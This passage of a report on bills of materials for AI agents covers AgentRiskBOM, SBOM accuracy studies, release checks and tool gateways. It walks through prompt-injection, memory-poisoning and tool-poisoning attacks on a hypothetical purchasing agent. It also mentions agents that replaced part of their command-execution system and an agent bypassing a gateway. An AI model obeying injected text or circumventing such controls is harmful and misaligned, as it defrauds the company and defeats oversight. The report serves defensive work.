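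The reviewer could not see from the data flow how large that payment might be, or whether a person would have to approve it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding an element for a system's autonomy, which it thought could help people assess the damage from a compromise. It decided against this, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements. As a result, an assistant that drafts payments and one that sends them could have nearly identical entries. An author could mention approval under "security controls" but is not required to.

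The elements are not mandatory and create no legal duties. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the document to change as AI develops, according to its announcement *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

### What the agent may do

AgentRiskBOM, the proposal the five assumptions come from, records the authority that the other two inventories leave out. It refers to an existing SBOM or SBOM for AI for details of packages and training data. Its fields form ten groups, shown here with a short entry for the purchasing assistant.

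Suppose that after the wrong payment in May, the company limits the accounting server to paying accounts in the vendor records, which the assistant can read but not change.

| Field group | What it records | Entry for the purchasing assistant, version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment, importance to the business | The purchasing department owns it; it pays vendors' invoices in the live accounts |
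| Model | Provider, version, hosting, link to an SBOM for AI | Hosted model; the host states the version; weight hash unknown |
| Prompts and policy | Prompt hashes, control of changes, trusted inputs, defences against injection | Hash of the developer's instructions; emails and contracts are untrusted |
| Tools | Source, protocol, description, permissions, side effects, risk tier | Email connector: read and send. Accounting server over MCP: read vendor records and orders, pay invoices. Hash of each description |
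| Memory and data | Sources, sensitivity, retention, logging of retrieval | Confidential emails and contracts; notes expire after 90 days |
| Orchestration | Framework, step limit, access to code, browser and network, sandboxing | Framework and version; at most 30 steps; no browser |
| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, highest tool tier, approval gates, emergency stop | Pays up to 5,000 euros alone; larger payments need approval; the head of purchasing can stop it |
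| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory, trust between agents | Not applicable |
| Audit | Which events the logs include | Prompts, retrieved text, tool calls and approvals, but not changes to memory |
| Provenance | Who or what generated the entry, when, signature, links to other inventories | Generated on 1 September; signed; links to the SBOMs of the framework and connector |

This short entry shows that the assistant saves notes but that its logs omit changes to memory, so an investigator might be unable to trace a poisoned note to the email that caused it.

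An owner can mark a field as unknown, not applicable or inherited from another inventory. The entry contains hashes of prompts instead of the prompts themselves. Dutta and Moharir chose hashes because companies would refuse to fill in a form that revealed confidential instructions or credentials.

A program then calculates a risk score out of 100 from six inputs:

- how autonomous the agent is;
- the risk tier of its most dangerous tool;
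- how sensitive its data is;
- how exposed it is to outside systems;
- how long its memory lasts;
- how weak its governance is.

The governance input rises when a high-risk tool has no approval gate, when logs or an emergency stop are missing, when nobody controls changes to prompts, or when credentials grant too much access. Dutta and Moharir don't give the weights of the six inputs in their paper, so a reader can't calculate the purchasing assistant's score by hand.

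The program also suggests controls. For example, if an agent communicates externally, the program recommends approval before sending and a list of permitted domains. If an agent keeps sensitive data in lasting memory, the program recommends retention limits, redaction, access control and logs of what the agent retrieves.

### Authority drift and the comparison of versions

Authority drift is a change in what a deployed agent can or may do. Dutta and Moharir's examples include adding a tool that can write data, giving the agent a broader credential, letting it keep memories for longer, and removing an approval.

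SBOMs tend to miss such changes because the list of software dependencies can stay the same. A supplier issues a new SBOM when it releases a new version of its software, but a company can change an agent's authority by editing a configuration file. The settings that determine this authority are also spread across prompts, tool registries, credentials and approval rules, which different people may manage. AgentRiskBOM puts them in one entry, so a program can compare the entry for a planned version with the previous one.

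Suppose a vendor changes banks in October and has to wait a week for its money, because no employee has updated its record. To avoid such delays, the purchasing department connects a function on the accounting server that changes vendors' bank details. The comparison might then look like this:

| Field | Version 7 | Version 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read records and orders, pay invoices | The same, plus change bank details | Flag: new tool |
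| Permission for vendor records | Read | Read and write | Flag: wider permission |
| Highest tool tier | Tier for payments | Tier for changing bank details | Flag if the company gives the new function a higher tier |
| Approval gates | Payments over 5,000 euros | Payments over 5,000 euros | No change |
| Model and framework | As before | As before | No change |

The two flags should stop the release until someone has reviewed it. The reviewer also needs to look at the row for approval gates. The comparison found nothing there because nobody removed a gate, but the new function never had one. The risk score can help, since a high-risk tool without approval makes the governance input worse.

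The new function also undermines an existing control. In version 7, a forged email could not redirect a payment, because the accounting server paid only accounts in the vendor records. In version 8, a forged email could get the assistant to change the vendor's record and then pay the new account. The payment rule did not change, so the comparison does not flag it. A person has to notice that permission to change vendor records defeats the protection on payments.

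The company could keep the function and require an employee to call the vendor before approving each change. The next comparison would show a new approval gate. The vendor might still wait a day, but an attacker could no longer redirect its payments with one email.

### How the researchers evaluated AgentRiskBOM

Dutta and Moharir wrote entries for 13 open-source agents of three types: coding agents such as Aider and OpenHands, document-retrieval agents such as PrivateGPT, and multi-agent systems such as CrewAI. All 13 entries fitted the schema. For each type, the field groups were on average more than 75 percent complete, so the format does not seem to require information that ordinary projects lack.

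They then compared AgentRiskBOM with three older kinds of inventory on 16 dimensions. An inventory got one point for covering a dimension with its own fields and half a point for partial coverage. They scored inventories of AI systems (AI-BOM) and of machine-learning models (ML-BOM) separately. The table splits each total into two parts.

| Inventory | Software, models and datasets (3 dimensions) | Agents (13 dimensions) | Total out of 16 |
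|---|---|---|---|
| SBOM | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| AI-BOM | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| ML-BOM | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| AgentRiskBOM | 1.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

The large difference in the totals comes from the choice of dimensions. Thirteen of the sixteen cover things AgentRiskBOM was designed to record, such as tool permissions and approval gates. It scores lower than ML-BOM on the other three because it refers to other inventories for those details. Eight dimensions for datasets and three for agents could have reversed the order.

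At least one of the zero scores is also debatable. AI-BOM gets no points for communication between agents, but the G7 elements, published a month before the paper, give multi-agent protocols as an example of data flow. Half a point would be fairer for an AI-BOM that follows those elements. This change would barely affect the total, and the broader finding that older inventories record little about an agent's authority would still hold.

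The next test used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as tool poisoning, missing approval and misuse of credentials. Dutta and Moharir listed the fields a reviewer would need to notice each category. For tool poisoning, these are the tool's source, the hash of its description, the date of its last review and what the tool may do. They then checked which inventories have the listed fields.

AgentRiskBOM made 100 percent of the applicable risk categories visible, compared with 20.9 percent for AI-BOM and 10.5 percent for SBOM. But the same people designed the schema and decided which fields each risk requires, so a perfect score is unsurprising. The scenarios involved no live attacks and tested only whether an inventory has a place for the relevant information. They did not test whether a reviewer would recognise the danger or whether an attack would fail.

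The researchers tested how well the program compares versions by making up to three random changes to each entry. These included adding tools, widening permissions, removing approval gates, switching off logs and changing the model's provider. The program found all 33 changes and classified each correctly.

A program that compares two structured files should find every difference, so this result mainly confirms that the software works. The researchers also put each change directly into the entry. In practice, an operator might add a function to the accounting server without anyone updating the purchasing assistant's entry, and the two versions of the entry would then look the same. The paper also gives no figure for how often the program flags harmless changes, and frequent false alarms would make reviewers less careful.

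The auditability scores are more informative about the agents themselves. They reflect what an agent logs, how long it keeps the logs, whether someone could tamper with them, and whether the project controls changes to prompts and records hashes of tool descriptions. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, the highest of the three types, and agents that retrieve documents averaged 21.0, the lowest. Dutta and Moharir conclude that many current agents can act without leaving enough evidence to reconstruct an incident.

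This supports their assumption about investigators, but thirteen open-source projects are a small sample and may not resemble commercial agents. A company can also add its own logging when it deploys an agent, so the low scores describe only what the projects themselves provide.

The risk scores separate the agents less well. The mean was 53.5 out of 100. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71.0, and was the only agent in the "high" band. No agent was in the lowest or the highest of the five bands, so the other 12 must be in the remaining two. The band labels would not help a company choose between most of these agents.

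Dutta and Moharir recalculated the scores with a different formula. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With only 13 agents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The two formulas gave the same label to only 6 of the 13 agents. They accept that the labels need calibration, ideally with security reviewers, and recommend using the score to decide what to review first.

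A company deciding whether to connect the purchasing assistant to its accounts needs attack tests as well as the schema entry. The entry shows what a successful attacker could make the assistant do, but not how easily an attack would succeed.

### Other inventories for agents

Chu proposed another agent bill of materials two months earlier, in the April 2026 survey. Its fields cover the model, the prompts, the tools and the software packages. The entry for a tool server gives its name, version, hash, permissions, signature and the date of its last security review. The inventory can also include a hash of the agent's starting memory, so that a company could notice if someone had altered that memory before a session.

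Both proposals record tool permissions and hashes of prompts. Chu's is better suited to checking whether each component is the one the company approved, while AgentRiskBOM is better suited to judging how much the agent may do with those components. After the change to the purchasing assistant, Chu's inventory could show that the accounting server had gained permission to write to the vendor records, but it has no field for whether a person must approve such a write.

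For closed models, Chu suggests a certificate from the provider that ties a model's name to a particular version of its API. The company would still depend on the provider's honesty, as with any signed statement from a model host. Chu supplies a schema and a program that checks entries against it, but leaves open how to generate the entries automatically.

*AgentFlow* (2026) addresses that problem with static analysis, which examines source code without running it. It identifies which agents can call which tools, which resources those tools can reach, and which checks protect dangerous actions. This could uncover a tool the owner forgot to declare. It is less useful for hosted tools whose code the company doesn't have, and source code often doesn't show which credentials somebody will give the agent later.

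*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes an inventory that covers only skills and records each one's version, content hash, declared permissions, dependencies and known vulnerabilities. Adding an instruction to a skill would change its hash, whereas an SBOM that leaves out text files would not record the change.

Agent-BOM, the graph for tracing an agent's actions, is also called an agent bill of materials. A supplier that promises "an agent bill of materials" could therefore deliver any of several quite different documents, so a customer should name the fields it needs, such as permissions, approval rules and hashes of tool descriptions.

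### Agent fields in standards and tools

Companies exchange bills of materials mostly in two formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. If these formats had standard fields for an agent's authority, a company could compare suppliers' entries automatically. By late 2026, both formats were moving toward such fields, but their published specifications did not yet include them.

Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7 of CycloneDX, a format that covers software, hardware, services and machine-learning models. Ecma International lists 12 kinds of document and related capabilities that the format supports, including ones for models and cryptography, but none specifically for agents.

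OWASP, which develops CycloneDX, plans to add them in version 2.0. *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announces the release for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. The new version would record an agent's *declared behaviour*, meaning what it may do, which tools it may call and where it needs human approval. A separate record of *observed behaviour* would show what the delivered system does. If the purchasing assistant changed a vendor's bank details and its declared behaviour didn't include that ability, comparing the two records could reveal the mismatch.

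Version 2.0 would also let companies exchange threat models, including trust boundaries, data flows and design assumptions, in the same format. The purchasing company could then record that it treats vendors' emails as untrusted, and an auditor could check the design against that assumption. The developer's plans don't show how many tools will support the new fields or how fully suppliers will complete them.

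Until then, developers can put information about agents into custom properties, which are pairs of names and values that anyone may define. OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, a draft, does this for a finance agent with two tools. The example records the agent's model and memory system and gives one tool the scope "read-only", but has no entry for approval gates. Custom properties are quick to adopt, but one supplier may write "scope" where another writes "permissions", and software that compares the two must be programmed to treat them as equivalent.

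Some tools have started to use such properties anyway. CycloneDX's *ai agent governance*, a set of rules for the project's own SBOM generator, includes a check for hidden characters in an agent's instruction and skill files. Attackers can use these characters to conceal text from a human reviewer. The check covers some non-code files that an ordinary SBOM may omit, but it does not record the agent's permissions.

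SPDX is at an earlier stage with agents. According to SPDX, the first release candidate of version 3.1 opened for review in January 2026. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes new profiles for services, hardware, safety, supply chains and operations, and updated ones for AI and datasets. Use cases for the security of AI agents appear only on the roadmap to the second release candidate. A draft ISO/IEC standard for SPDX 3 also has profiles for AI and datasets but none for an agent's permissions. It defines a class named "Agent", but this is part of the format's general core, so searching for the word can give a misleading impression of what the standard covers.

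## What a bill of materials can and cannot prevent

Even if the company deploys version 8 of the purchasing assistant with a complete, signed entry, a forged email can still redirect a payment, because the accounting server doesn't check the entry before carrying out a call.

### Four conditions

A bill of materials is a declaration about a deployment. It can help to prevent harm only if:

- someone has recorded the relevant fact;
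- the record is current, so it describes the version that is running;
- a person or a program checks it;
- the check leads someone or something to act, for example by blocking a release.

Suppose the company records a dangerous new permission with a probability of 0.9. If it has recorded the permission, the entry is current with a probability of 0.8. If the entry is current, someone checks it in time with a probability of 0.7, and after a check the company acts with a probability of 0.9. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how small gaps add up:

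0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45

A company with fairly good habits at every step would act on the danger less than half the time.

The multiplication is valid only because each probability is conditional on the steps before it. If half of a company's departments always complete all four steps and the other half never complete any, each step happens in 50 percent of cases overall. Multiplying these overall rates would give about 6 percent, but the share that completes all four steps is actually 50 percent, because a department that completes one step always completes the next.

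In the first example, raising the probability of a check from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the chance that the company acts to 0.58, while recording every dangerous permission increases it only to 0.50. This company would gain more from checking the bill of materials more reliably than from recording more in it. The company may still act too late, and a payment limit may stop the attack without any record, so the chance that the company acts is not the chance that the attack is prevented.

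### What the record can do at each moment

The table assumes the company has an accurate SBOM and an accurate agent entry. Each cell describes what the record enables and, after the semicolon, names the control that must provide the protection.

| Threat | Before deployment | During operation | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerable component | Lists the library and version; a scanner has to match them to known flaws, and someone has to update the library | Shows which agents use a library when a new flaw appears; an update or a shutdown has to remove the danger | Shows whether the flawed version was present; server logs have to show whether anyone exploited it |
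| Stale description | States what the tool should do; a test call has to show what it does | Gives testers an expected result; repeated test calls have to reveal a change | Identifies the approved description; the server's records have to show when the behaviour changed |
| Description changed after approval | Stores a hash of the approved text; a reviewer has to judge that text first | Supplies the hash for comparison; the framework has to withhold the tool | Shows which text the company approved, if it kept a copy; session logs have to show what the model read |
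| Tool malicious from the start | Names the publisher and the permissions; inspection and tests have to find the malicious part | Lists the addresses the tool should contact; a network filter has to block the others | Shows which agents have the tool; staff have to remove it and replace its credentials |
| Injected instruction | Marks emails as untrusted and lists the tools within reach; the agent's design has to keep email text away from payment decisions | Cannot identify the message; limits at the affected system have to contain the harm | Shows which events the agent logs; the logs have to contain the message |
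| Broad credential | Shows the credential's scope; the service that issues it has to narrow it | Gives the permitted scope; the affected system has to refuse other calls | Shows how far an attacker could have reached; access logs have to show how far he did |
| Missing approval | Shows a high-risk tool without a gate; someone has to add the gate | States when approval is necessary; the gate has to stop the call | Shows whether the rules required approval; the approval log has to show whether anyone gave it |
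| Contaminated memory | Shows what the agent saves and for how long; software has to label each note's source | Gives the expiry date; software has to delete old notes and stop the others from relaxing a check | Shows which memory stores to search; logs have to link each note to its source |
| Trust between agents | Shows which agents share memory or delegate; a token service has to reduce authority at each step | Lists the permitted delegations; the receiving system has to check who made the original request | Shows which agents may have received bad data; message logs have to show which ones did |

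A bill of materials helps most with broad credentials and missing approvals, because the company chose these settings and can change them. It helps least with a tool that was malicious from the start, since the publisher won't declare the malicious behaviour. An injected instruction arrives in a message that did not exist when the company wrote the bill of materials, so the bill can only show what such a message might lead the agent to do.

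A cell in the table is useful only if the record has the necessary fields. For persistent memory, Dutta and Moharir require the record to state the type of memory, its retention policy, its access controls and whether the agent logs what it saves. For credentials, they require it to state the scope, how the company stores and replaces the secret, and whether the agent has more access than it needs.

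### An attack in several steps

Several weaknesses can combine into an attack that none of them would allow alone. Suppose the following happens to the purchasing assistant:

1. In September, while version 7 is running, an outside email leads the assistant to save a note: "The paper vendor confirms changes of bank account by email."
2. In October, the purchasing department deploys version 8, which can change vendors' bank details without approval.
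3. In November, an email in the paper vendor's name announces a new account. The assistant finds its note, accepts the email as confirmation and changes the vendor's record.
4. A week later, the employee asks the assistant to pay the vendor's invoice for 1,840 euros. The order is open, the amount is below the limit and the account is in the vendor records, so the accounting server pays the attacker.

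| Step | What the record could show | What could have stopped the step |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant saves the note | Notes last 90 days, and the logs omit changes to memory | A source label that prevents the note from relaxing a check |
| The department adds the function | A new tool and a wider permission, with no new approval gate | A release check that blocks version 8 until it has a gate |
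| The assistant changes the account | Emails are untrusted, but nothing about this email | A call to the vendor before the change takes effect |
| The server pays | A 5,000-euro limit, which the payment respects | A waiting period after every change of account |

The company's best chance to prevent the payment is in October, when a reviewer can use the record to see the danger before any money moves. The record cannot stop the payment if the reviewer approves the release anyway.

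After the theft, the entry for version 8 shows that the assistant could have changed every vendor's account, so the investigator needs to check all the vendors, not just the one that complained. She may be unable to trace the note, because the logs omit changes to memory.

Matsuoka analyses such combinations by looking for a *cut set*, a group of controls that together close every route to the harm. Here, the attacker has at least two routes. He can plant the note first or send a single email persuasive enough to work without it. Deleting suspicious notes closes only the first route, while requiring a call to the vendor closes both, as long as the employee uses a phone number the attacker could not have supplied.

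Removing one part after an attack can also leave the others in place. If the company deletes the November email but keeps the note, the next forged email may work just as well. Restoring the assistant from an October backup would bring the note back. Matsuoka therefore recommends protecting the recovery process and tracking the source of everything an agent saves. The agent entry can help by listing the memory stores and tools the company has to clean or rebuild.

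### How accurate SBOMs are

Agent inventories are too new for there to be much evidence of how they work in practice, but researchers have studied software bills of materials (SBOMs) extensively. Software packages should be easier to list than what an agent is authorized to do, because package managers already track them.

*Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used SBOM generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. It compared each SBOM with the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every package the project installs, including indirect dependencies.

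| Generator | Average share of JavaScript packages found | Average share of Rust packages found |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The JavaScript figures are low largely because Syft and Trivy, by design, often leave out development dependencies, which programmers use to build and test software but don't ship to customers. This can make sense for a customer who wants to know what the finished product contains. But build tools such as Nx are usually development dependencies, and the malicious versions of Nx attacked the developers' own computers.

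Syft also treats development dependencies inconsistently. It left out all 4,930 of them for a project that used the package manager npm, but included all 1,724 for a project that used pnpm. A customer who sees only the finished SBOM cannot easily tell whether the generator left them out.

Without a lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM. A customer who searches an empty SBOM for a vulnerable library will find nothing and may wrongly conclude that the product is safe. None of the three generators filled in the supplier field, and only cdxgen recorded hashes. A company with an SBOM from Syft or Trivy would therefore have had no hash to help it detect an altered copy of an extension.

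Bill-of-materials generators often disagree about the same software. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them on 3,287 projects written in C/C++, Java and Python. On average, two generators agreed on only 7.8 to 12.8 percent of packages, depending on the language. In a repeat of the experiment a year later, the average generator agreed with its older version only about half the time.

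These averages make the best generators look worse than they are, because they include generators that define a package very differently. Syft and cdxgen agreed on 64 percent of packages in Java projects. Low agreement also doesn't show which generator is wrong. Both studies used source code from public repositories, and a supplier that creates the SBOM while building its product may get better results.

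The choice of tool also affects how many vulnerabilities a company finds. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which nine tools found between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application. It also reports that generators often miss software installed by hand. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) recommends lockfiles as a partial remedy, but generators can misread those too.

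CISA's 2026 Minimum Elements call for a software bill of materials (SBOM) to list every component, but leave out of scope how to confirm that the list is accurate and complete. Recipients can look for missing components using source repositories or tools that analyse the finished program. The required signature shows who signed the SBOM and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it lists every component.

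The results for these generators don't support an expectation of accurate data, though an appendix to the same document says that better technology now allows recipients to expect it. A company should therefore compare a few SBOMs with the software it has installed, and treat an empty list as an error until the supplier explains it.

### Whether recipients use SBOMs

An accurate SBOM is useful only if someone receives and reads it. Wang, Wu and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90 percent of 341 organisations were implementing or planning an SBOM strategy. But *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) reports that few organisations produced SBOMs and that recipients' use of them was "not yet happening".

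The two findings are compatible, since an organisation can plan to produce SBOMs without planning to read anyone else's. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that participants at an industry meeting in March 2025 were still unsure how to create and use SBOMs. One participant had received few customer requests for them but used them internally to track components. If this is typical, the hypothetical 0.7 for checking the record is optimistic for a customer but may be reasonable for the producer.

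CISA says that SBOMs significantly improve an organisation's response time to new vulnerabilities. This is plausible, but CISA gives no measurements, and none of the studies above measured response times. A fair test would have to compare similar organisations with and without SBOMs, since those that keep good inventories probably also install updates faster.

After finding a flawed library in a product, a company still has to learn whether the product uses the flawed part. Suppliers can use a security advisory, for example in a format called VEX, to report that it doesn't. Without such advisories, a company with a perfect SBOM could spend days updating software that was never at risk before fixing the software that is.

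### Release checks

A company can make its agent record binding by refusing to deploy anything the record doesn't list. AgentRiskBOM's program only compares one declaration with another, so to find an undeclared change, the release check has to compare the declaration with the deployment.

For version 8, the check could fetch the current list of tools from the accounting server, read the permissions of the assistant's credential and load the framework's approval rules. If the function for changing bank details appeared on the server but not in the entry, the check would block the release. It should also block a release if any of this information is missing, because otherwise an unavailable server would pass the check.

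A stricter method is to generate the framework's configuration from the bill of materials entry, so that nobody can add a tool without declaring it. Because the same file documents the tools and configures the framework, the documentation and the configuration are less likely to differ.

Release checks miss changes that happen between releases. The accounting server's operator can add a function, and an administrator can expand the credential's permissions without changing the assistant. The company therefore has to repeat the comparison while the assistant is running. A release check also accepts a dangerous change that someone has declared, unless a rule or a reviewer rejects it.

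### Attestations

An attestation can connect a declaration to evidence of how the software was made. With in-toto, the owner of a software project signs a plan that lists the steps, such as testing and packaging, and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its input and output files. A customer can then check that the right parties performed every step and that nobody altered the files between steps.

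If Anthropic had published such attestations for its Claude Code extension, and Cursor's marketplace had checked them, the altered file would have failed. The malicious change to Amazon Q would probably have passed, because it entered through the project's own release process. Attestations expose departures from the approved process, but they can't show that the process catches malicious code. They also fail if an attacker steals the signing keys.

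Dutta and Moharir describe in-toto as a complement to AgentRiskBOM because in-toto covers the software's integrity, not the agent's authority. The purchasing assistant could have a perfect attestation for every component and still be able to change bank details without approval.

### Inventories derived from code

*AgentFlow* (July 2026) derives an agent's inventory from its source code. It recognises 143 programming constructs from five agent frameworks, such as the commands that define an agent or attach a tool to it, and turns them into a graph of the components and the data that can move between them.

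The researchers compared its inventories with those of three other programs on 100 projects.

| Program | Projects analysed | Components listed | Relationships listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 98 | 2,295 | 1,008 |
| Trusera AI-BOM | 100 | 3,615 | 0 |
| Drako Agent BOM | 100 | 971 | 107 |
| Cisco AI BOM | 100 | 141 | 22 |

Relationships between components matter because a list of an email-reading agent, a question-answering agent and a payment function doesn't show which agent can make payments. Trusera's program found more components, but most were models and software packages, and none were agents. Drako's program found agents and tools but did not connect them. However, the paper gives no error rate for AgentFlow's inventories, and a longer list isn't necessarily more accurate.

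In a related task, AgentFlow searched 5,399 projects for paths by which text in a prompt could influence a sensitive tool call, and found them in 238 projects (4.4 percent). The most common danger was sending data to the outside. Of 100 reports checked by hand, 73 described real vulnerabilities. In most of the 27 false alarms, the path existed but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had assumed, for example because it could only read a database.

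Researchers examined 100 agents that had sensitive tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found vulnerabilities in 9. If unreported agents greatly outnumber reported ones, AgentFlow could miss more vulnerabilities than it finds. The lack of an AgentFlow report is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

The analysis takes a median of 14 seconds per project, which is fast enough to run at every release. For the purchasing assistant, it might find that the code attaches the function for changing bank details without an approval rule. The analysis would be less reliable if the assistant loaded its list of tools from the accounting server only after starting, because the function would then not appear in the code.

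AgentFlow covers only Python programs and excludes finished products such as Claude Code. It doesn't look inside the tools, so it would accept a payment function whose code contradicts its description. It can also report paths that the agent would never take.

### Refusing undeclared tools

The company could also enforce the entry each time the assistant calls a tool. A gateway program between the model and the tools would hold a copy of the approved entry. For each proposed call, it would look up the tool, compare the hash of its description with the one in the entry, and check the parameters against the declared limits. It would refuse any call that the entry doesn't permit.

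With the gateway, a tool missing from the entry doesn't work until someone declares it, so the department that wants the tool has a reason to complete the form. The four probabilities matter less here because the company no longer relies on someone noticing the omission, which would be a hidden danger without the gateway.

The gateway enforces the declared authority even if it is too broad, so it would not have stopped the November attack if the purchasing department had declared the function for version 8. It also can't detect that a hosted tool has changed while its description stayed the same, or that a permitted payment is based on a forged invoice.

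The assistant must also be unable to bypass the gateway. If it can run code and read the accounting server's password, it can call the server directly. The company should therefore keep the password in the gateway and run the gateway outside the assistant's environment. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents replaced part of the system that executed their commands, which shows why this separation matters.

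### False assurance

Critics of bills of materials have good reason to worry that a completed form will make people feel safe. All six generators that Wang, Wu and colleagues tested filled in every field that the SBOM formats require. CycloneDX requires only two, the format's name and version. The researchers call this a "dangerous illusion of completeness", because a document can satisfy the format and still contain little information about the software.

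Agent records carry the same risk. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that an incomplete entry can hide a danger and say that AgentRiskBOM is not a safety certificate. But without a record, the reviewer of version 8 would have to search several systems to find the new permission, and might not think to look. The sensible response is to make gaps visible and act on them. For example, the company could refuse to deploy an agent that can spend money if its approval rules or credential scope are marked "unknown".

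### Help for attackers

A detailed inventory can also help an attacker choose a target. An SBOM may show that a product contains a vulnerable library. The purchasing assistant's entry would be even more useful to the attacker, because it shows that an invoice for 4,900 euros needs no approval and that nobody logs changes to memory.

Attackers can often identify the components of ordinary software by examining the product, so a software bill of materials saves them work but may not tell them anything new. Defenders with many products to check gain more from the list. This argument is weaker for an entry describing an agent, because outsiders can't easily discover a company's approval limits.

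But a company does not need to publish that entry. CISA allows access controls on SBOMs, and the company can apply stricter ones to its agent record. It could share the list of software components with customers and show the limits, credentials and gaps in logging only to its own reviewers. It should also assume that an attacker may learn the limits anyway, perhaps from a former employee, and cap the total the assistant can pay in a day.

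Keeping an SBOM secret doesn't protect it from manipulation. According to the literature review *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), an attacker may be able to alter its contents by exploiting differences in how SBOM generators read project files. This is another reason to compare the SBOM with the installed software.

### Paperwork

Evidence about how bills of materials are used supports the complaint that they are paperwork. Participants at the March 2025 meeting discussed SBOMs as a "checkbox", and interviewees in the study of organisations' security tasks expressed similar views. If a supplier generates a file to satisfy a contract and the customer stores it unread, both have spent money without reducing any risk.

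Participants at the meeting also argued that a supplier willing to provide an SBOM is more likely to be open about its software and to fix security problems. That may be true while suppliers have a choice, but providing one will be a weaker sign of this once the law requires every manufacturer to produce an SBOM. A better argument for SBOMs is that companies already use them internally, so they are useful to people who need the information they contain.

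A company can ask which person or program will use each field of its agent record. The gateway needs the list of tools, the release reviewer needs the approval rules, and an investigator may later need last spring's credential scope, even if nobody has read it until then. If the company can't name a user for a field, it should remove the field or stop asking employees to fill it in by hand.
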